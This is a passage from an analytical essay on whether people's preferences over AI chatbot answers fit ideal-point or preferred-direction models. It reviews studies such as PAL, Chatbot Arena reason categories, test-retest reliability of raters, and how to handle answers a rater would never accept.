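For the survey about chatbots, the learned distance predicted 76.7% of preferences, close to the average for all 11 sets. The standard embedding predicted 69.7%, and retraining it did not help. On conflict cases the learned distance predicted 67.5%, the lowest of any set. The learned map's similarities were also only weakly related to people's actual ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.33, against 0.63 and 0.72 in the two surveys on abortion.

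The 76.7% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because participants rated only six statements, and the same six appeared in both training and the test, which covered 30 people. A map can do fairly well here by learning which statements most people like. Every scoring rule that Blair and colleagues compared uses the participant's own text, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from popularity alone.

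Six statements are also too few to test the geometry. In 20 dimensions, six points can produce all 720 possible rankings, so assuming that each person has an ideal point doesn't rule out any ranking. The model can make predictions only because it bases each ideal point on what the person wrote. The survey suggests that people's opinions about chatbots, in their own words, help to predict which statements they will like, but it doesn't show that a few comparisons would have been enough to find their ideal points.

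### Raters as mixtures of a few types

PAL, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed for AI training, applies ideal points to actual answers. It assumes that the population has a small number *K* of *prototypes*, which are typical ideal points **p**<sub>1</sub>, …, **p**<sub>*K*</sub>, and that each rater is a mixture of them:

$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}=1.$$

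With two prototypes, every rater is on the segment between them, and with three, every rater is inside the triangle they form. Once a researcher has learned the *K* prototypes from earlier raters, locating a new rater means estimating only *K* − 1 numbers, even if the map has hundreds of dimensions. If real people fit this model, a short questionnaire could locate a new rater on a very complicated map.

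PAL predicts choices well when raters fall into distinct groups. In one test, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of pictures and simulated two groups of users who preferred different colours. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single set of preferences. The test shows that PAL can find such groups, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show that real raters form them.

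The test on real people used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. PAL predicted 59.3% of labellers' choices on new pairs with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Allowing for different ideal points therefore made almost no difference.

Chen and colleagues blame the data, because the labellers had to follow a strict rubric and the organisers kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers' own judgements. People who apply someone else's criteria aren't showing their own preferences. In one such dataset, a collection of AI-generated pictures, different users who judged the same pair in the training data agreed 94% of the time.

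This is a good reason to expect little benefit from extra prototypes, but it doesn't explain why one prototype did so badly. If the rubric had made everyone apply the same standard, a single ideal point should have predicted their choices well, but it was right only 59% of the time. Perhaps the summaries' coordinates lacked the information the labellers used. PAL took them from a small embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which got only 8% of the conflict cases right in the tests by Blair and colleagues. Better coordinates may not be enough, though, because a rival method that fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model reached only 61.7%. Many of the summaries may have been so similar that labellers were close to guessing. Having labellers judge some pairs twice, with and without the rubric, would help separate these explanations.

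Chen and colleagues' 2025 version of PAL emphasises efficiency more. On a larger collection of judgements about pictures, it was 2.5% more accurate than the best other method, with 156 times fewer learned parameters. This is useful to engineers, but it is weak evidence that raters have different ideal points. Their 2024 paper reported that PAL could beat existing models with just one prototype.

Even a large benefit from extra prototypes would not show that raters have a best amount of some quality. As we saw, adding one dimension turns any vector model into an ideal-point model. PAL's network can place the options anywhere, so it can reproduce a vector model, and we can't tell from a good fit which of the two models describes the raters.

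### Few dimensions without a peak

Most recent methods for personalising reward models don't use distance at all. They typically give rater *i* a weighted sum of a few reward functions that everybody shares:

$$r_i(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,g_k(x).$$

Such a model is *low-rank*, because a table of every rater's reward for every answer would have rank at most *K*. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* gets a similar saving by limiting how the parameters of raters' reward models can differ.

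An ideal-point model in *d* dimensions is also low-rank, with *K* = *d* + 1, because its quadratic term counts as one more shared function. Unlike in a general low-rank model, this term has the same negative weight for everyone. If a low-rank model predicts people's choices well, that is evidence for few dimensions, but not for or against preferences that peak at an ideal point.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for a small set of preferences in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI systems. GPT-4o read 18,319 of these comparisons and listed reasons why the visitor might have preferred the winning answer, producing 4,469 different reasons. The researchers grouped these into categories and dropped the rare ones, leaving 21 that cover more than 89% of the original reasons. Clarity came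 up in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

The figure of over 89% that Vodrahalli and colleagues report is the share of reasons that fit into the categories. They describe it as the share of variation in preferences between individuals that the categories capture, but their method doesn't use information about which visitor made which choice, so it can't measure that. Clarity can be the most common reason for choosing an answer without being a dimension on which people differ, because nobody wants a less clear answer. The researchers also point out that the site included many weak models, which made clarity and accuracy matter more. Matters of taste might come up more often with today's models.

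In a check of the reasons, 50 people saw both answers and were asked why someone else had chosen the winner. More than 70% of the time they picked the reason GPT-4o had given, and about 8% of the time they picked "other reasons". The categories are evidently plausible explanations, but that doesn't make them coordinates in a spatial model.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model propose named dimensions with opposite ends, such as "public" and "private" for moral dilemmas, and then found the corresponding directions in a 4,096-coordinate text embedding. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, 10 to 15 such dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation between options. For AI answers, 15 dimensions captured only 6%, while the best possible 15 would have captured about 43%.

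These percentages describe how answers differ, not how people's opinions of them differ. An embedding encodes thousands of differences that no reader cares about, so 6% could be enough to capture the ones that matter to people. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved predictions of new choices, compared with using random dimensions. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run this experiment on AI answers. Their model assumes that each person always prefers one end of a dimension to the other, so it could not have detected a preference for an amount in between.

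*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests short questionnaires with an AI tutor that can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions and chooses between two answers to each. The tutor uses these choices, and those of earlier students, to decide which styles to show next. The test measured how far the two answers shown fell short of the student's favourite. Compared with showing two styles at random, the method removed 44–48% of the avoidable shortfall.

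So 24 comparisons can be useful, even though each one also has to serve as an ordinary tutoring session. But a language model simulated the students. The tutor also gave each style a separate weight for each student, plus one more weight for how well a style suited the question. With only six styles, this approach requires no assumption about distance or peaks.

A small collection of reward functions can reproduce the overall choices of a very varied population. A good match is therefore not evidence that there are only a few types of people, and it doesn't tell us the number of dimensions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) mixes several reward functions to match the share of people who prefer each answer. It proves that the number of functions needed depends on the accuracy required, not on how varied the population is. Opinion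 polls work for the same reason. If we pick 25 people at random, the share of them who prefer one answer will typically be within 10 percentage points of the share in the whole population, however many kinds of people it contains.

### Keeping track of who answered

To find out whether individuals have ideal points, researchers need to know which answers came from the same person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* notes that developers usually collect preference data without keeping this information. The paper proves that if each person always wants more in some direction, and researchers can ask about any direction, one comparison from each of a very large number of people is enough to work out the average direction but not how widely people differ. Two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the whole distribution of directions.

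Asking the same question twice, unlike asking a new one, can show whether people disagree because they hold different opinions or because they are unsure. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and split evenly. They may form two camps with firm opinions, or they may all be unsure and choosing at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers to forced choices are not enough to distinguish these cases. If everyone answers twice, two different people disagree half the time in both cases, but a person with a firm opinion never disagrees with herself, while a person choosing at random does so half the time. More generally, subtracting how often people disagree with themselves from how often they disagree with each other measures the lasting differences between them.

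Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people say they have no preference. Otherwise, someone who thinks two answers are equally good has to vote for one, and that vote looks the same as a weak opinion. Their proof assumes that a person's two judgements are independent given her lasting views, so someone who remembers her first judgement would make opinions look firmer than they are.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well on answers that were similar in overall quality but divided opinion. This suggests that people's tastes differ in ways that a single quality score misses, but it doesn't show whether each person's preferences peak at an ideal point.

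The same paper describes a practical problem for mapping AI answers. When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers were usually very alike, and different models also gave similar answers. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. If two answers hardly differ on the quality a rater cares about, we learn little about her ideal point from her choice between them. It would be better to request deliberately different answers.

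PRISM, Community Alignment and OpenAI's collective alignment data all record which person gave each judgement. Researchers could therefore use these datasets to compare ideal-point models with preferred-direction models, by learning a map from some people's judgements and testing it on other people's.

### Asking again after three days

People do not always judge AI answers the same way twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 people compared answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice for 51 pairs (68%).

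If the changes came from independent mistakes, a reversal rate of 32% would mean that each judgement had a 20% chance of being wrong. The true figure may be lower, because participants could say that the two answers were about the same, and switching to that option counted as a change. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% is uncertain by at least 10 percentage points in either direction.

People who had called one answer much better chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those who had called it slightly better. We would expect this if people waver most when they are near the boundary between two options. But the samples are too small to be sure the difference is real, and even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time.

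With an error rate of 20%, each answer would carry at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1. Identifying a ranking of 100 options in the plane would then take at least about 85 answers on average, compared with 24 from a perfectly consistent rater. That is still far fewer than the 573 answers that sorting may need even without errors, but at one minute per answer, 85 answers would take almost an hour and a half.

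A person's answers can be unreliable even when their ideal point is stable. In the American policy survey, about 31% of people crossed the median on a typical issue within six weeks, yet people's positions on the common dimension hardly moved. The same could be true of judgements about AI behaviour. Ten people and one repeat are too few to tell, and three days is too short to show slow changes, such as people getting used to an assistant that remembers them.

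### Looking for a best amount

The experiment with stored facts also offers a hint about peaks. The researchers gave the AI systems three instructions about how freely to use what they knew about the person.

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with personal facts | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
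| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked personalised answers less as the answers used more personal facts. They slightly preferred the lowest level of use to none, but clearly preferred none to the highest level. If this result holds up, the best amount for the group is small but not zero.

The evidence for a peak depends only on the first row, where the gap is less than three percentage points. Without that row, the table fits a simple preference for less personal detail. No one directly compared two levels of personal detail, either. As with the green beans, a group average does not show how many individuals had a best amount. Half the people might want as much personal detail as possible and the other half none.

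A peak could also come from two qualities, one that people always want more of and one that they always want less of. The paper's model of people's choices has separate features for how relevant the personal facts are and how many unjustified assumptions the answer makes about the person. If using more facts adds relevance at first and then mainly adds assumptions, people will like a moderate amount best. This is Coombs and Avrunin's explanation of single peaks. The same people have an ideal point on a map with one coordinate for the amount of personal detail, but a preferred direction on a map with separate coordinates for relevance and assumptions.

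Visitors in the Chatbot Arena data often seemed to want a more thorough answer, and often a more concise one, which is another possible sign of ideal points. A person with an ideal length would want more when both answers are too short and less when both are too long. But the same pattern would appear if some people always liked long answers and others always liked short ones, or if the right length depended on the question. GPT-4o also had to phrase every reason as a wish for more of something, so no reason could be "about the right amount".

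Researchers could test this directly by writing three versions of an answer that differ only in warmth, length or caution, and asking each rater to compare all three pairs. In a vector model, nobody prefers the middle version to both others. A rater who chose at random would still do so a quarter of the time, so each rater should repeat the comparisons on another day or with other requests. The versions also need to differ enough that, for most people, the lowest has too little of the quality and the highest has too much.

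### Things a rater will never accept

Some people may refuse to trade certain qualities against others. The five earlier answers about household cleaners range from a flat refusal (A) to a full answer (E). A second rater might want as much information as possible but never accept an answer that could help a poisoner. She would rank the answers D, C, B, A, E. Her preferences have a single peak at D, so they seem suitable for an ideal-point model.

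The trouble starts when we put her on the same line as the first rater, who ranked the answers C, D, B, E, A. Writing each letter for the position of the answer, the first rater's ideal point must be below the midpoint of C and D, because she prefers C, and above the midpoint of A and E, because she prefers E to A. The second rater prefers D to C and A to E, so for her everything is the other way round. Together they require

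$$\frac{A+E}{2}<\frac{C+D}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{C+D}{2}<\frac{A+E}{2},$$

which is impossible. Both raters have single-peaked preferences on the scale of detail, but no spacing of the answers fits them both.

An adaptive questioner would badly misjudge the second rater. If the answers are evenly spaced from 1 to 5, her choice of D over C puts her ideal point above 3.5. The midpoint of A and E is 3, so the questioner would wrongly infer that she prefers the full answer (E) to the flat refusal (A). It would never ask her to compare the two, even though she feels most strongly about that comparison.

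We can repair the map by adding a coordinate for whether an answer could help a poisoner. The second rater's ideal point then lies far away on the harmless side, so on this coordinate she behaves as if she had a preferred direction. But each prohibition may need its own coordinate, and the questioner has to think of it in advance. The repair is also only approximate, because however far away we put her ideal point, under the model a harmless answer could still be bad enough in other ways that she would choose the harmful one.

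Asking about prohibitions separately seems better. A rater could first rule out the kinds of answer she would never accept, and the questioner could then look for her ideal point among the rest. For the second rater, this leaves A, B, C and D, and her ranking of them is consistent with any ideal point between the midpoint of C and D and the far end of the scale. This method requires a few extra questions but no assumption about how prohibitions trade off against anything else.

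### One person, many requests

A rater may also want different kinds of answers to different requests. Someone who likes brief answers about programming may want a long story for her children. In the Chatbot Arena data, humour and engagement hardly ever seemed to matter for questions about computer science, but they mattered much more for the arts. Puech and colleagues give the example of a student who wants a proof when asking about a definition and numbered steps when asking for a calculation. Halpern and colleagues argue that preferences are fluid and depend on context, and they avoid assuming that any person or group has fixed preferences.

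If a rater had an unrelated ideal point for every kind of request, 40 answers about household cleaners would be no help in predicting what she wants from a poem. The questioner would have to start again for each kind of request, so a short questionnaire would no longer be enough.

PAL's second version assumes that people's preferences change in related ways. Each prototype is now a function *g<sub>k</sub>* that gives an ideal point for every request *c*, and a rater's ideal point is

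$$z_i(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,g_k(c).$$

The ideal point moves from one request to the next, but the rater's weights on the prototypes stay the same. For example, one prototype might stand for people who want short code and short stories, and another for people who want short code and long stories. A rater's judgements about stories would reveal her weights on the two, but her judgements about code would not, because the prototypes agree there. The questioner therefore has to choose requests on which the prototypes differ, as well as which answers to compare.

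This version of PAL scores answers by an inner product, so it doesn't test for a peak. But it does predict that a person's weights carry over from one kind of request to another. Researchers could check this by estimating people's weights from one kind, such as advice about health, and using them to predict the same people's choices about another, such as fiction. If the predictions are no better than those for an average person, the questioner needs a separate questionnaire for each kind of request.
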